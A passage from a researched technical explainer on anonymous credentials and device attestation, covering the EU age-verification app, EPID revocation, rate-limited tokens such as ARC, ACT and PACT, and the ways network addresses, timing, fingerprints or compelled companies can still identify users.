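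Collusion between an issuer and a website is harder to rule out, because the issuer needs very little storage to keep a record of which user received each proof. A hash takes 32 bytes, so hashes of 30 proofs for each of ten million users would take up about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. If a website later handed over a proof it had received, the issuer could hash it and look up the user, whose identity document it had already checked.

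The Commission's analysts originally rated the threat of collusion between issuers and websites as high. The low rating for the remaining risk depends on issuers keeping no record of individual proofs and websites deleting each proof after checking it. The threat model describes this remaining risk as "a legal and governance problem more than a technical one", because a regulated issuer would have to break the rules and a website would have to help. This is a reasonable judgement about how likely collusion is, but users cannot see whether an issuer is keeping hashes. Users of the first TPMs could not check what the privacy certification authority kept either.

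A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for this trust, since nothing the website receives matches the issuer's records. According to the threat model, outside experts, including the security company Trail of Bits, reviewed Longfellow in 2025, and its developers fixed the problems they found. If somebody found a serious flaw later, the specification would let apps switch off the zero-knowledge method and continue with plain proofs, which websites must always accept. Age checks would keep working, but users would have only the weaker privacy protection of plain proofs.

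### Required on paper, switched off in the app

When the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, first reviewed the specification, zero-knowledge proofs were optional and no compatible system was available. By April 2026, the sample Android app had the feature ready to activate but the iPhone version did not, according to Biometric Update's *Breaking down the European Commission's white label age verification app*. In August, the Commission revised the specification to make zero-knowledge proofs the mandatory method, with plain proofs as the fallback.

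That same month EFF reported that the feature was still off in the publicly available version and on only in a closed demonstration build. The report is consistent with the specification, which sets out what an app must do but cannot change software that people have already installed. Anyone using an app with the feature off has the protection described in the right-hand column of the table and is exposed to collusion.

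The Commission's public promises are broader than that. It says on its website that nobody can correlate a user's visits to different services, but with plain proofs this is true only if the app works correctly and the issuer follows the rules. How far the promise holds in practice depends on the national apps. The Commission calls its own software a reference, not a finished product, so the Danish and French versions may behave differently from the build that EFF described.

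Even with zero-knowledge proofs turned on, some users will have to send a plain proof because their browser lacks the Digital Credentials API or their phone cannot produce a zero-knowledge proof. The API is a fairly new way for browsers to communicate with identity apps, and *How It Works* makes zero-knowledge proofs available only through it.

EFF also reported that a security researcher's browser extension got the app to accept the same over-18 token repeatedly. The threat model rates the remaining risk from replayed proofs as "None", because every answer must include a fresh random value from the website. Its ratings are for a production app with all the required protections, so they are a poor guide to the safety of an early build.

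### Does the app require particular hardware?

The sharpest dispute is over tying credentials to specific hardware. On the Android app's GitHub page, a user objected that this would make open systems harder to support. Linuxiac's *EU Age Verification Project Mandates Hardware-Bound Attestation* quotes a maintainer's reply that hardware-bound attestation was "a requirement of this project, not an implementation detail we can simply drop". A forum thread of the same title quotes the response of GrapheneOS, which makes a security-focused version of Android. GrapheneOS argued that hardware attestation would achieve nothing for age verification and would lock people into iPhones or Android phones certified by Google.

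The current threat model appears to contradict the maintainer, because it says that the specification does not require hardware-enforced binding of credentials to a device. The conflict mostly disappears once the different requirements are separated:

- **Storing keys in secure hardware.** The app must do this on every phone that has such hardware. Phones without it can still take part.
- **Making a credential impossible to move to another phone.** The specification does not require this. The Commission accepts a medium risk of copying because it considers shutting out older phones worse, and it leaves stricter binding open for future versions.
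- **Using an approved app.** This is mandatory. Issuers must refuse any app whose provider is not on the Commission's list.
- **Passing Google's or Apple's integrity check.** The threat model is inconsistent. One passage calls Play Integrity and App Attest an example of a suitable mechanism, but a table of mandatory duties for anyone launching a real app includes setting up both.

The maintainer was therefore right that hardware keys are part of the design, but the specification does not bind every credential to a particular phone. GrapheneOS's objection applies most strongly to the last requirement. A national app that refuses every phone that fails Play Integrity's standard check will refuse phones running GrapheneOS. On an iPhone, an Apple service makes the equivalent decision using undocumented criteria, as A-SIT Plus notes.

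Anyone may compile the app from its published source code, but issuers will not give a home-made version real credentials unless its provider gets onto the Commission's list. According to Linuxiac, a Linux user could scan a website's code with an approved phone, but the design includes no wallet for Linux itself.

The project uses these restrictions to guard against "holder bypass", in which the person who has the phone copies the credentials or tampers with the app. The European Commission's *Production hardening guide* names this as the main threat. Without the restrictions, an adult could supply proofs to any number of children. The issuer therefore has reason to treat the owner as a possible attacker and check the owner's software. A zero-knowledge proof cannot settle this part of the dispute, because it only hides the phone from the website, and the issuer rejects an unapproved app before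 issuing a credential.

van Gend (2026), in *Europe's Age Verification Push Raises Privacy Issues Beyond Data Confidentiality*, sees a further risk in the technology's convenience. The easier it is to ask for a private proof, the more services may ask for one, and users who can refuse only by staying out have little real choice. Van Gend also notes that some companies want a face or fingerprint check with every proof, because an anonymous proof makes it harder to tell whether the right person is presenting it. The Commission rejected tying each proof to the enrolled person's biometrics as a disproportionate invasion of privacy for a yes-or-no question about age. The app's own fingerprint or face check confirms only that the person has permission to use that phone.

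### Can the issuer follow a user around the web?

EFF claims that the issuer of a credential "could track every time that credential is used". It describes a token that verifies the user at every login, creating a constant link back to the issuer. In the current European design, the website never contacts the issuer, so the issuer receives no notice when somebody uses a credential.

The claim does fit some other systems. If a website has to ask the issuer whether a credential is still valid, the issuer learns about each use, which Brave calls the "phone home" problem. The European specification avoids this by letting credentials expire instead of requiring a way to cancel them individually. It permits countries to add a list of cancelled credentials, which could expose users, depending on how websites consult it.

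EFF's concern is also partly justified for plain proofs. An issuer that colluded with some websites could identify visitors to those sites, but not to others. The issuer could also learn roughly how often a person proves their age. On a phone limited to plain proofs, someone who returns for a new batch every week is probably using about 30 proofs a week.

With zero-knowledge proofs, the issuer cannot trace uses from the proofs themselves, even with a website's help. This protection does not cover network addresses or other clues outside the proof. EFF's finding that the feature was off therefore supports its concern better than its general description of how the proofs work does.

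EFF also worries that a government could press an issuer to cut somebody off. Users have to return to an issuer and identify themselves again at least every three months. An issuer could refuse to renew a person's credentials and shut them out of every website that requires a credential, even without knowing which websites they visit.

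## How can a broken or abused device be shut out if nobody knows which one it is?

An issuer can refuse to renew a credential because it knows who is asking. But a website that receives an anonymous proof cannot tell which device to block if the proof came from a stolen key or the visitor later attacks the site.

### One stolen key, any number of false devices

In 2018 researchers disclosed Foreshadow, an attack that could extract the attestation key from an Intel processor with SGX. With that key, an attacker could write an ordinary program that posed as a protected SGX machine and signed valid attestations. *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2019) points out that Intel's privacy design made the damage worse, because a relying party could not tell which key had made a signature. One leaked key could therefore serve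 every fake machine until Intel revoked it. The researchers' original summary, in Schneier on Security's *Speculation Attack Against Intel's SGX*, concluded that one compromised machine was enough to erode trust in all of them.

This applies most strongly to unlinkable signatures. If a service provider had chosen linkable signatures, it would have seen the same pseudonym from every false machine.

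Intel issued updates against Foreshadow, but researchers have since extracted keys from newer hardware. Intel acknowledges in *TEE.fail* (2025) that a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue extended earlier attacks on third-generation Xeon servers to the fourth and fifth generations and Xeon 6. SecurityWeek reported that the attack also affects AMD's protected memory, and that the stolen attestation keys can help defeat the equivalent protection on Nvidia's AI chips.

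The 2025 attack requires physical access to the machine. That is some reassurance to a bank renting servers in a guarded data centre, but not to an authority checking on the owners themselves, because owners have that access.

Newer Intel servers each sign with their own certificate. If a checker sees the same certificate in a thousand places, it can block that certificate without blocking other machines. If the signatures were perfectly unlinkable, the checker couldn't detect this reuse, so it would have to either accept the fake machines or reject the real ones too.

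### Publishing the stolen key

The oldest way to shut out a device works when somebody finds its stolen key. In *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation*, Brickell and Li describe a revocation manager who looks for keys that thieves have published and adds them to a list. Every DAA or EPID signature contains a pseudonym computed from the chip's secret, so a verifier can compute the pseudonym each listed key would have produced and compare it with the one in the signature.

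In the earlier example, the chip with the secret 7 showed the shop the pseudonym 2 on Monday. If 7 is on the list of leaked keys, the shop computes the same pseudonym from it and rejects the signature.

The device does no extra work. A website that uses one name all day can compute the pseudonyms of all the leaked keys each morning and look up each visitor's pseudonym among them. If every signature uses a new random name, the site has to go through the whole list of leaked keys for every visitor.

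Publishing a key also harms the honest owner of the chip it came from. Anyone who has kept old signatures can test them against the key and identify the ones that chip made, including those from before the theft. And the method doesn't stop a thief who keeps the key private, as anyone making money from it probably would.

### Proving that a bad signature is somebody else's

EPID can block a key that nobody has published, as long as the revocation manager has one signature made with it. The manager puts two numbers from the bad signature on a list: h, the hash of the name, and N, the pseudonym. Every device must then prove that it did not make that signature:

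1. The device computes its own pseudonym for the same h and divides it by N. The result is 1 only if the device made the bad signature.
2. It raises the result to a random power and sends that number. Any power of 1 is still 1, so a guilty device cannot disguise it, while an innocent device's number looks random.
3. It proves, in Schnorr's way, that it used the secret in its own credential. The verifier checks the proof and makes sure that the number is not 1.

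Working modulo 23 again, suppose the list contains h = 3 and N = 2, from the chip whose secret is 7. A chip whose secret is 5 gets 13 for its own pseudonym. Dividing 13 by 2 gives 18, because 18 × 2 = 36, which leaves 13 when divided by 23. If the chip picks 4 as its random power, it sends 18⁴ mod 23 = 4. The chip whose secret is 7 gets 2 ÷ 2 = 1, and it can only send 1 because every power of 1 is 1.

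According to Intel's developer documentation, the device makes one of these proofs for every entry on the list. If attackers had compromised 0.01 per cent of 5 billion devices, the list would hold 500,000 entries. At an assumed 1 millisecond per entry, a device would need more than eight minutes to prove anything. That assumption is probably about right for an ordinary computer, since Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) reports that a client takes 0.7 to 1.7 milliseconds to prepare proofs for two newer kinds of credential. At 100 bytes per proof, the device would also have to send 50 megabytes.

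*PEREA*, a paper on anonymous revocation, notes that the work for the website's server in EPID also grows in proportion to the list. If the server needed a millisecond per entry, a site with 100 visitors a second and a list of 500,000 entries would need 50,000 processor cores for these checks alone. *PEREA* proposes a scheme in which the server's work does not grow with the list.

Dividing devices into groups, as Intel did, makes the lists much shorter and the proofs much faster. If each group of 2.5 million devices had its own list, the same rate of compromise would put 250 entries on it, and a proof would take a quarter of a second. Each owner's device would then be hidden among 2.5 million instead of 5 billion, which is still a large number. But each list would keep growing for as long as its group existed.

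Intel also made it possible to revoke a whole group. This is useful when a flaw affects every machine of one type, because the manager doesn't have to find each broken one, and repaired machines can join a new group.

A dishonest manager could track an innocent visitor by adding the visitor's signature to the list and waiting for a device that fails to complete the proof. The failure would show that the same visitor had returned. The device can check the list for its own signature before it answers, but refusing to answer would also suggest that the visitor had returned. Owners would be safer if everyone received the same public list and the manager had to justify each entry.

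### Pseudonyms and expiry dates

A website can also detect a stolen key by how often it is used. If the site requires a pseudonym that changes daily, a thousand fake devices sharing one key will all show the same pseudonym that day. The site might allow each pseudonym 20 visits a day and refuse the rest. This method needs no revocation list or manager, but it lets the site link an honest owner's visits within the same day.

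A thief can get around the cap by spreading visits across many websites. Twenty visits a day to each of 1,000 websites add up to 20,000, but nothing looks unusual at any single site.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen copy. If a credential lasts one day, the copy stops working within a day unless the thief can renew it. Shorter lifetimes also mean more work for issuers. If 5 billion devices renewed daily, issuers would receive about 58,000 requests a second, compared with about 4,100 if credentials lasted two weeks.

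Expiry helps only if the issuer knows which device to refuse. The issuer may notice renewal requests for one key coming from many places at once. But a website that catches an abusive visitor cannot tell the issuer which device the visitor used, so a careful thief who renews on schedule can continue the abuse.

### Credentials with a built-in limit

Much of the abuse websites face depends on volume. If a credential allows only a modest number of uses, stealing one gains the thief little, and nobody has to identify its owner. Basic Privacy Pass tokens are already limited like this, because the issuer hands out a fixed number and each works once. But Cloudflare points out that if a client with 100 tokens turns abusive after its first or second visit, nobody can cancel the rest.

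Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) replace the many tokens with one credential that a device can use up to N times at each site. For each use, the device picks a number between 1 and N that it has not used there before. It computes a tag from its secret, the site's name and that number, and proves that the tag is correct. The site rejects any tag it has already seen, so it refuses the device after N visits, when every number has been used. Tags for different numbers look unrelated, so the site cannot link the visits.

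*Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2025) mentions a small leak in ARC. If two visits show the same number with different tags, the site can tell that they came from different devices, which slightly reduces the number of devices each visit could have come from.

A device could defeat the limit by collecting many credentials. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way to prevent this for automated programs that visit websites. The program gets a signed statement from a checker. At each new site, it uses Longfellow to prove that it has such a statement, and shows a marker computed from a secret, the site's name and the current period. The marker is always the same for that site and period, so the site issues only one ARC credential per marker. The program does the slow Longfellow proof once to get that credential,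 then uses much faster ARC proofs for the visits that follow.

Using this design for device checks would make an extracted key much less valuable. A thousand fake devices with the same key would have to share one device's allowance at each site.

### A balance that the site can change but not see

A site cannot cancel an ARC credential once it has issued it. Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) allow this by giving the credential a hidden balance. Suppose a device has 12 credits and a request costs 5:

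1. The device shows a one-time number, so that it cannot use the same credential twice.
2. It proves that its balance covers the price. The remainder is 7, which it can write in binary as 4 + 2 + 1. It proves that each hidden digit is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the remainder. With only 3 credits the remainder would be −2, which no such digits can produce.
3. The site returns a new credential with a new one-time number. It can add a refund to the hidden balance without learning what the balance is.

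The site can refund nearly everything after a normal request and little or nothing after a suspicious one. If it is confident that it is under attack, it can decline to return a credential. Cloudflare argues that blocking a user because of one request is risky, since many attacks only become recognisable over a series of requests. A falling balance lets the effects of several suspicious requests add up, even though the site cannot tell that they came from one person.

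Schlesinger and Katz note that a device must wait for its new credential before making its next request, so a thief cannot use one credential on many machines at the same time. Honest browsers also have to wait, whereas ARC lets them make several requests in parallel.

Cloudflare measured how long these methods take. The table applies its figures to 1,000 uses by one client.

| Method | Server's work to issue | Server's work to accept | Can the site cut the client off early? |
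|---|---|---|---|
| RSA tokens | 2,690 ms | 37 ms | No |
| Elliptic-curve tokens, issued as a batch | 99 ms | 57 ms | No |
| ARC | 1.3 ms | 740 ms | No |
| ACT | 0.3 ms | 1,785 ms | Yes |

ACT therefore costs the server nearly 2 milliseconds per request, which is affordable for most websites but would add up under a heavy attack.

In their current forms, ARC and ACT credentials work only where the issuer and the website share a secret key. A site still has to decide whether to issue a first credential to a new visitor. If it gives one to anybody who asks, a blocked visitor can ask for another.

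### How PACT ties the limit to something scarce

Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which Cloudflare and its partners announced on 22 June 2026, are meant to solve this problem. The main design came out of a workshop at Cloudflare's London office in May, according to Schlesinger (2026), a Google engineer who took part.

Mozilla's *PACT* argues that a website doesn't need proof of approved software if it can hold each visitor to a limit. The limit must depend on something an attacker can't cheaply obtain in bulk. This can be a subscription, an account or a phone number instead of a certified device.

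A company that vouches for its users is called an Anchor, and what it gives them is an Endorsement. A Moderator sets the limits for a website and issues Credentials with a changeable state, such as an ACT balance. The website can be its own Moderator. Suppose a customer of a VPN company, which hides users' network addresses, visits a shop for the first time:

1. The VPN company has already acted as an Anchor by blindly signing a marker chosen by the customer's browser. It limits how many of these Endorsements each customer gets.
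2. The shop's Moderator sends the browser a list of the Anchors it trusts.
3. The browser shows the marker and proves that one of the listed Anchors signed it, without revealing which one. The Moderator makes sure that nobody has used the marker there before.
4. The Moderator issues a Credential with a starting balance.
5. On later visits the browser presents the Credential. The Moderator learns only whether the balance is high enough, and returns a replacement with a higher or lower balance, or none.

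Step 3 matters because the name of the Anchor could reveal where the visitor has an account, and a list of several Anchors might identify the visitor. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier's *MoLE Protocols* (2026) uses a "1-of-n" proof to hide the Anchor's name. The usual way to build such a proof relies on the fact that anyone who knows the challenge in a Schnorr proof in advance can fake an answer.

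Suppose the Moderator trusts three Anchors. The browser needs a separate challenge for each, but a hash fixes only their total, say 10 modulo 11. The browser picks 4 and 9 for the two Anchors that did not endorse it and fakes those answers. The third challenge then has to be 8, since 4 + 9 + 8 = 21, which is 10 modulo 11. The browser could not choose this challenge, so it needs a real Endorsement to answer it. All three answers look equally valid to the Moderator.

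*MoLE Protocols* also allows a browser to use Longfellow with a credential the user already has, such as a driving licence on a phone. The licensing authority would not need to take part, but it would then have no control over how many Endorsements people could get from its credentials.

The design has gone to the IETF as *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026). It is meant to protect the visitor's privacy even if Anchors and Moderators collude. Apple's tokens, by contrast, require the checker and an independent issuer not to collude, according to Mozilla.

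The July 2026 version of the design was an individual proposal that the IETF had not endorsed, and several parts of the protocols were still missing.

### When the Anchor is the weak point

A visitor blocked in PACT can return with another Endorsement. Schlesinger and colleagues calculate that an attacker who has E Endorsements, and who can make X requests before losing a Credential, can make X × E requests in total. With 200 requests per Credential and five Endorsements, that is 1,000. Moderators therefore want Anchors that cover most honest users while giving each person few Endorsements.

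Hiding the Anchor makes this harder. A Moderator can't tell a bank's customers from people who only confirmed an email address, so it can't give the customers more access at the start. Mozilla accepts that everyone must start with the access suited to the weakest Anchor on the list, though visitors can earn more through good behaviour.

An attacker who stole an Anchor's signing key could make unlimited Endorsements and collect new Credentials from every Moderator that trusted that Anchor. The Moderators would see the abuse but not which Anchor it came through. A stolen chip key causes the same problem but is less harmful in one respect, because a single device is normally entitled to only a few Endorsements.

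Mozilla proposes computing a score for each Anchor without exposing individual visitors. Browsers would attach the Anchor's identity in encrypted form, and several servers would jointly add up how much abuse came through each Anchor. No single server could read an individual visitor's entry. This is plausible, because Mozilla has long worked on such systems for collecting statistics. But the feedback section of the July draft contains only a note on what it should discuss. Until the scores exist, a Moderator could drop Anchors one at a time to see when the abuse stops, but this would turn away honest users in the meantime.

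A Moderator could also use the hidden balance to identify visitors. It could give each of 1,000 visitors a different balance, then later charge a visitor one credit at a time until the balance ran out. The number of charges would show which visitor it was. Schlesinger and colleagues therefore want browsers to limit how often they present a Credential during one visit.

### Can a system be decentralised, anonymous and accountable?

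Two months before the PACT announcement, Cloudflare described a "rate limit trilemma" in which a system can have only two of decentralisation, anonymity and accountability. The open web is decentralised and anonymous, but a blocked visitor can return under a new identity. Logging in with an account from another company is decentralised and accountable, but it reveals who the visitor is. Cloudflare said that no widely deployed system gives the same user both anonymity and accountability, and argued that a system that did would probably need rules and somebody to enforce them.

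EPID is at least a partial counterexample to that last point. Intel put it into a very large number of chips, and it could block an abusive device without identifying it. Intel's figures don't show how often anybody used the signature lists, so EPID shows that the combination is feasible but not that it worked well at scale. It otherwise fits the trilemma, since Intel controlled who could join.

Cloudflare does not prove that a system cannot be private, open and accountable at once, and its conclusion calls for one that is all three. PACT shows how close a system might come to this. Any website can become an Anchor or a Moderator, visitors stay anonymous, and bad behaviour has consequences. But those consequences apply to a Credential rather than a person, and the easier it is to get new Endorsements, the less time they last.

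The trilemma is more convincing as a description of the pressures on such a system. Suppose an attacker with one Endorsement can make 200 requests before a Moderator cuts them off. If 1,000 websites each moderate themselves, the attacker may be able to make 200 requests at each, or 200,000 in total. If one Moderator covers all the sites, the total is 200. Schlesinger and colleagues concede that Moderators benefit from size. Websites that want more accountability therefore have a reason to use a few large Moderators, even though the protocol lets them choose freely.

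### Which rules need a named offender

Rescorla and Barnes examined which controls on automated programs still work when the programs' operators are anonymous. A site can still limit the number of requests, or require that an operator has paid or met some standard, but it cannot keep lists of operators to allow or refuse, or audit what one of them did. The table applies the same reasoning to devices.

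| Rule | What can enforce it | Who has to know which device it is |
|---|---|---|
| At most 100 requests a day per device | ARC or ACT | Nobody |
| Access only for devices that passed a check | A condition for getting the credential | At most the issuer or checker |
| No more access for whoever made this bad request | EPID's signature list, or refusing to return an ACT credential | Nobody |
| No access for a device reported stolen | Refusal at the next renewal | The issuer |
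| A review of everything one device did last month | Linked records of its use | The reviewer |
| A fine for the owner of a device that caused harm | A way to trace the proof to the owner | Whoever imposes the fine |

The third row shows that a website can block the device behind a bad signature without learning who owns it. The owner goes unpunished and may never learn why the device stopped working. If the key was stolen, the honest owner loses access along with the thief, and the website has no way to warn the owner.

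Limits also don't stop abuse spread across many devices. Rescorla and Barnes warn that credential stuffing, in which attackers try stolen passwords on many accounts, becomes harder to detect. If 10,000 devices each try one password, every device stays within its limit, and the site cannot use the credentials to connect the attempts. It would have to rely on other signs, such as network addresses.

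A limit on use also can't prevent harm that takes only one use. A device allowed one request a day can still use that request to steal a database. Blocking the device afterwards protects other potential victims, but a court needs a name to hold somebody responsible. It would have to get the name from evidence outside the proof or from a manager who can trace signatures. Brickell and Li deliberately left that power out of EPID.

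## What can still identify the owner when the proof is anonymous?

Other information can identify the owner even if the proof's cryptography works perfectly. The proof reaches the website from an internet address, at a particular moment, through a browser with its own settings, and perhaps on a page where the owner has logged in. Shops and manufacturers also keep records of who bought or registered a device. A court could use any of these to identify the owner, so it may not need to break the proof.

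### Addresses and timing

How much an internet address reveals depends on how many people share it. Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, studied the logs of a company that delivers web pages around the world. They looked for addresses whose traffic rose and fell smoothly each day, which suggests that many households share the address, because a single household's traffic is erratic. Under IPv4, the older address system, fewer than 2 per cent of active addresses had this pattern, but they carried over 40 per cent of the traffic. Many visitors therefore share an address with a group of other people, though the group may be small, since about 75 subscribers are enough to produce the pattern.

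IPv6, the newer system, has so many addresses that people rarely need to share one. In *WikIPedia*, Rye and Levin (2025) collected 19 million IPv6 addresses that Wikipedia and its sister sites had published in place of usernames for people who edited without logging in. They note that most IPv6 addresses correspond to a single device. Devices are supposed to change these addresses often, but in December 2024 nearly 3 per cent contained an identifier from the network hardware, which can stay the same for a long time. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of research on web tracking, internet providers also change addresses on predictable schedules, which undermines the protection that changing them provides.

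Timing can identify a device even if its address is hidden. In the earlier example, an issuer signed 600 requests a second, and comparing times narrowed one visit down to about 300 phones. A second visit is usually enough to identify the right one. Suppose a forum knows a member only by a nickname, and the member logs in on two different days, fetching a token each time. The issuer handles about 52 million requests a day. If each phone makes one request a day at a random time, the chance that any of the 299 wrong phones also matches the second visit is less than 1 in 500. The forum and the checker could then connect the nickname with an account in the owner's real name.

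Fetching tokens in advance prevents this. If the phone could have collected its token at any time in the previous day, all 52 million phones remain candidates. But a site may refuse these tokens to guard against resale.

### Fingerprints, logins and sales records

Websites can read a browser's version, language, screen size, graphics hardware and other details, which together are called a browser fingerprint. Berke, Bacis and colleagues collected 13 such details from 8,400 consenting people in the United States (*How Unique is Whose Web Browser?*, 2024). About 60 per cent had a combination that nobody else in the sample had. Older people and people with lower incomes were more likely to have a unique fingerprint.

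A fingerprint that is unique among 8,400 people may not be unique in the world. Berke and colleagues cite a 2018 study of more than 2 million fingerprints from a French news site, of which only a third were unique. The fingerprints in their own sample carried 12.1 bits of information, enough to narrow a group of devices by a factor of about 4,400. That would leave about 900,000 candidates among 4 billion devices. The true number of candidates is probably lower, because an estimate from a sample of 8,400 cannot exceed about 13 bits, however distinctive the browsers are.

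Fingerprints also change, 80 per cent of them within 10 days according to *SoK*. A fingerprint is therefore poor evidence that two visits months apart came from the same device, but it can help a site pick out one person among the few who share an address.

Somebody near the device can also recognise its radio signals. *StateFi* (2025) matched Wi-Fi devices by their transmission patterns. In a public square, a single burst identified the right device only 1.5 per cent of the time, but groups of ten bursts raised this to 80 per cent. In a classroom and a laboratory, accuracy exceeded 89 per cent. The operator of a café or railway station could receive these signals, but a distant website could not.

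Logging in gives the website an identity directly. The RFC Editor's *Partitioning as an Architecture for Privacy*, a guide to keeping identifying information apart from other data, points out that using one email address at two sites lets them link the accounts, even if the user hides their network address from both. Software can also reveal the user's identity without their knowledge, for example by including an email address in an error report sent through an anonymous channel.

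Sales and enrolment records are harder to use. A shop may have recorded the buyer's name and the device's serial number, but an anonymous proof contains no serial number to look up. If the proof reveals something unusual about the hardware, however, such as a model that only three people in a region bought, the shop's records may name all three.

### How visible labels divide the crowd

If half of all devices have a certain label, seeing it halves the number of devices that could have made a proof. With k independent labels of this kind, that number shrinks by a factor of 2ᵏ, so 20 labels shrink it by a factor of about a million.

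Suppose 4 billion devices each prove that they run approved firmware, and each proof also shows the firmware version, the chip family and the country. With 200 versions, 50 families and 200 countries, there are 2 million possible combinations. That is an average of 2,000 devices per combination, but the number varies widely from one combination to another.

| | Owner of a common device | Owner of a rare device |
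|---|---|---|
| Share of devices in the same country | 20% | 0.01% |
| Share of those with the same chip family | 10% | 0.1% |
| Share of those with the same firmware | 30% | 0.5% |
| Devices that match all three | 24 million | 2 |

In practice, the labels are correlated. For example, a firmware version may run on only one chip family, so many combinations of labels would have no owners and the rest would have more on average. This makes most owners harder to identify, but it does little for someone with old firmware on an unusual chip in a small country.

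Davidson and colleagues compare an anonymity set of two devices with one of 2³², about 4.3 billion. Owners in both sets have unlinkability in the formal sense, since the protocol doesn't reveal which device made the proof, but in the smaller set a guess is right half the time.

Some labels are less obvious than a country or a version number. A website could ask for tokens from 20 different issuers and note which ones the visitor can supply, which gives about a million possible combinations. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that devices limit how many issuers they use with each site. The date of an issuer's key can also be a label, because it shows roughly when the token was issued. If the issuer that handles 52 million requests a day changed its key every hour, each token would belong to a crowd of about 2 million. Changing the key once a year would keep the crowd large but give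 a thief longer to use a stolen key.

Designers can also add an identifying detail by accident. *Democratizing Measurement of Critical Mobile Infrastructure* (2026) describes numbered encryption keys that messaging apps publish so that others can contact their users. On devices other than iPhones and Macs, one of those numbers roughly gives the device's age in months. If ages were spread evenly over five years, that number alone would narrow a crowd to one-sixtieth of its size.

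### A key made for one person

A dishonest issuer can mark one target by giving them a public key that nobody else receives. The same trick would defeat direct anonymous attestation. The target's tokens contain a hash of that key, so any website working with the issuer can recognise those tokens. With a separate key for each of 1,024 groups, the issuer could attach 10 bits of identifying information to every token.

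Building one permanent key into every device would prevent this, but the whole system would fail if somebody stole the key. Devices need a way to accept new keys and still confirm that other devices received the same ones. Davidson (2023), in *Key Consistency and Discovery*, surveys several methods:

- **Ask a mirror.** A mirror is a server that fetches the issuer's key and gives every device the same copy. The device compares this copy with the key it received.
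- **Ask the issuer anonymously.** The device requests the key again through a network such as Tor. The issuer can't tell that the target is asking, so it doesn't know when to send the special key.
- **Use a public log.** The issuer publishes its keys in a record that anyone can read and nobody can secretly change. A special key would either be missing from the log or visible to anyone who looked for it.
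- **Make extra keys expensive.** The device encrypts its token with a key derived from the issuer's public key, without indicating which public key it used. The server has to try them all. If each attempt took a tenth of a second, trying a million keys would take more than a day.

*Checking Resource Consistency with HTTP Mirrors* (Beurdouche, 2023) turns the mirror method into a protocol. The mirror keeps each key for a minimum time, so the issuer cannot change keys between one device's request and the next. If the copies differ, the device must not use the key, but it can choose another issuer or let the user solve a CAPTCHA.

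These checks depend on the people running them. A mirror that works with the issuer can also give the target the special key. Beurdouche recommends that a party the user already has to trust, such as the checker, run the mirror. That avoids revealing the user's activity to another company, but it adds no independent observer. Logs help only if somebody reads them. The web already has public logs for website certificates, but Davidson notes that most software accepts a certificate without first checking the log's evidence.

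An issuer could also defeat a check by listing too many keys. With a million keys on its official list, the issuer could give each of a million devices its own key, and every comparison would still succeed. An IETF draft on Privacy Pass checks warns that they are meaningless if the list has no size limit.

### Relays that separate the address from the content

A single relay, such as an ordinary VPN, hides the user's address from websites, but its operator can tell who the user is and which sites they visit. Two relays can split this information. In Apple's Private Relay, the device encrypts its traffic in two layers, so that only the first relay receives the device's address and only the second can read which website the device is visiting.

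The device needs to hide its network address both when it gets a token and when it spends one. If it uses a relay only to visit the website, the issuer or checker may still record its real address.

Relays also reveal some information about their users. According to *Recent Trends on Privacy-Preserving Technologies under Standardization at the IETF* (2023), Private Relay can preserve the user's rough location so that local services work, and a network observer can recognise its traffic from the addresses of the first relays. The observer learns that somebody is using a relay, but not which site they are visiting.

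The design assumes that the two relay operators do not combine their records. The RFC Editor document states that no technical measure can currently guarantee this. It suggests contracts that forbid logging and sharing, audits of compliance, and adding more companies so that more of them would have to cooperate to combine the records. In the discussion *Possible IAB Adoption of draft-kpw-iab-privacy-partitioning*, a critic replied that the two operators in current deployments have a contract with each other. Such a contract could forbid sharing records, but it also creates a business relationship between companies that are meant to be separate.

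Relay operators could match incoming and outgoing traffic without decrypting it, because a burst of data that enters the first relay soon leaves the second. Adding dummy traffic would hide this pattern, but according to the RFC Editor document, the expense usually prevents it. Relays also hide each user better when more people use them. This favours a few very large operators, which are easier for a government to find and compel.

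### When one government can compel every company

Suppose a user's privacy depends on four companies keeping their records apart, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of leaking its records. The chance that all four leak is 1 in 10,000. This calculation justifies adding companies as a defence against thieves and dishonest employees. It fails if one government can order all four to hand over their records, because the disclosures are then no longer independent.

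The government still could not match an Apple token to the blinded request behind it, because no information linking the two ever existed. But it could collect the checker's list of accounts and times, the relays' addresses and the website's visits, then compare the times as in the forum example. If the companies had kept no logs, an order for past records would produce nothing, but an order to start logging would expose future visits. Choosing relays in different countries would help only if their governments did not cooperate.

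Some governments could also watch the network. *RECTor* (2025) describes how an observer who controls large networks, or the exchange points where they meet, can match traffic entering Tor with traffic leaving it by comparing timing and volume. The observer would not need help from any relay operator.

An order to the device's manufacturer to alter its software or hardware could do the most damage. *Privacy Pass is Anamorphic* (Kutyłowski and Sobolewski, 2026) showed that such changes can hide an encrypted message in values that are supposed to be random. Anyone with the right key can read the message and link the user's tokens. The values still look random to everyone else, and even an auditor with the issuer's private keys could not detect the message. The method works on both standard types of Privacy Pass token and on ARC, the rate-limited credential.

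Hidden messages in a device's output are especially serious for device checks, because owners cannot inspect the secure hardware that protects the keys. For tokens that any website can verify, Kutyłowski and Sobolewski propose a separate watchdog program that destroys the hidden message by mixing fresh random numbers into the device's messages. A manufacturer could block the watchdog by making the device sign its messages or send them to the issuer over a secure channel.

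The same hidden message could serve a lawful purpose. Kutyłowski and Sobolewski suggest dividing the key between several organisations, so that enough of them would have to agree before they could identify a malicious user. Existing tokens and servers would still work. A court could then learn who owns a device that caused harm, but every owner would depend on those organisations to refuse improper requests, and a government that could compel enough of them could identify anyone.

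The table sorts the protections by what they depend on.

| Protection | Depends on | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer can't match a token to the blinded request it signed | Mathematics | A device that hides an identifier in the token |
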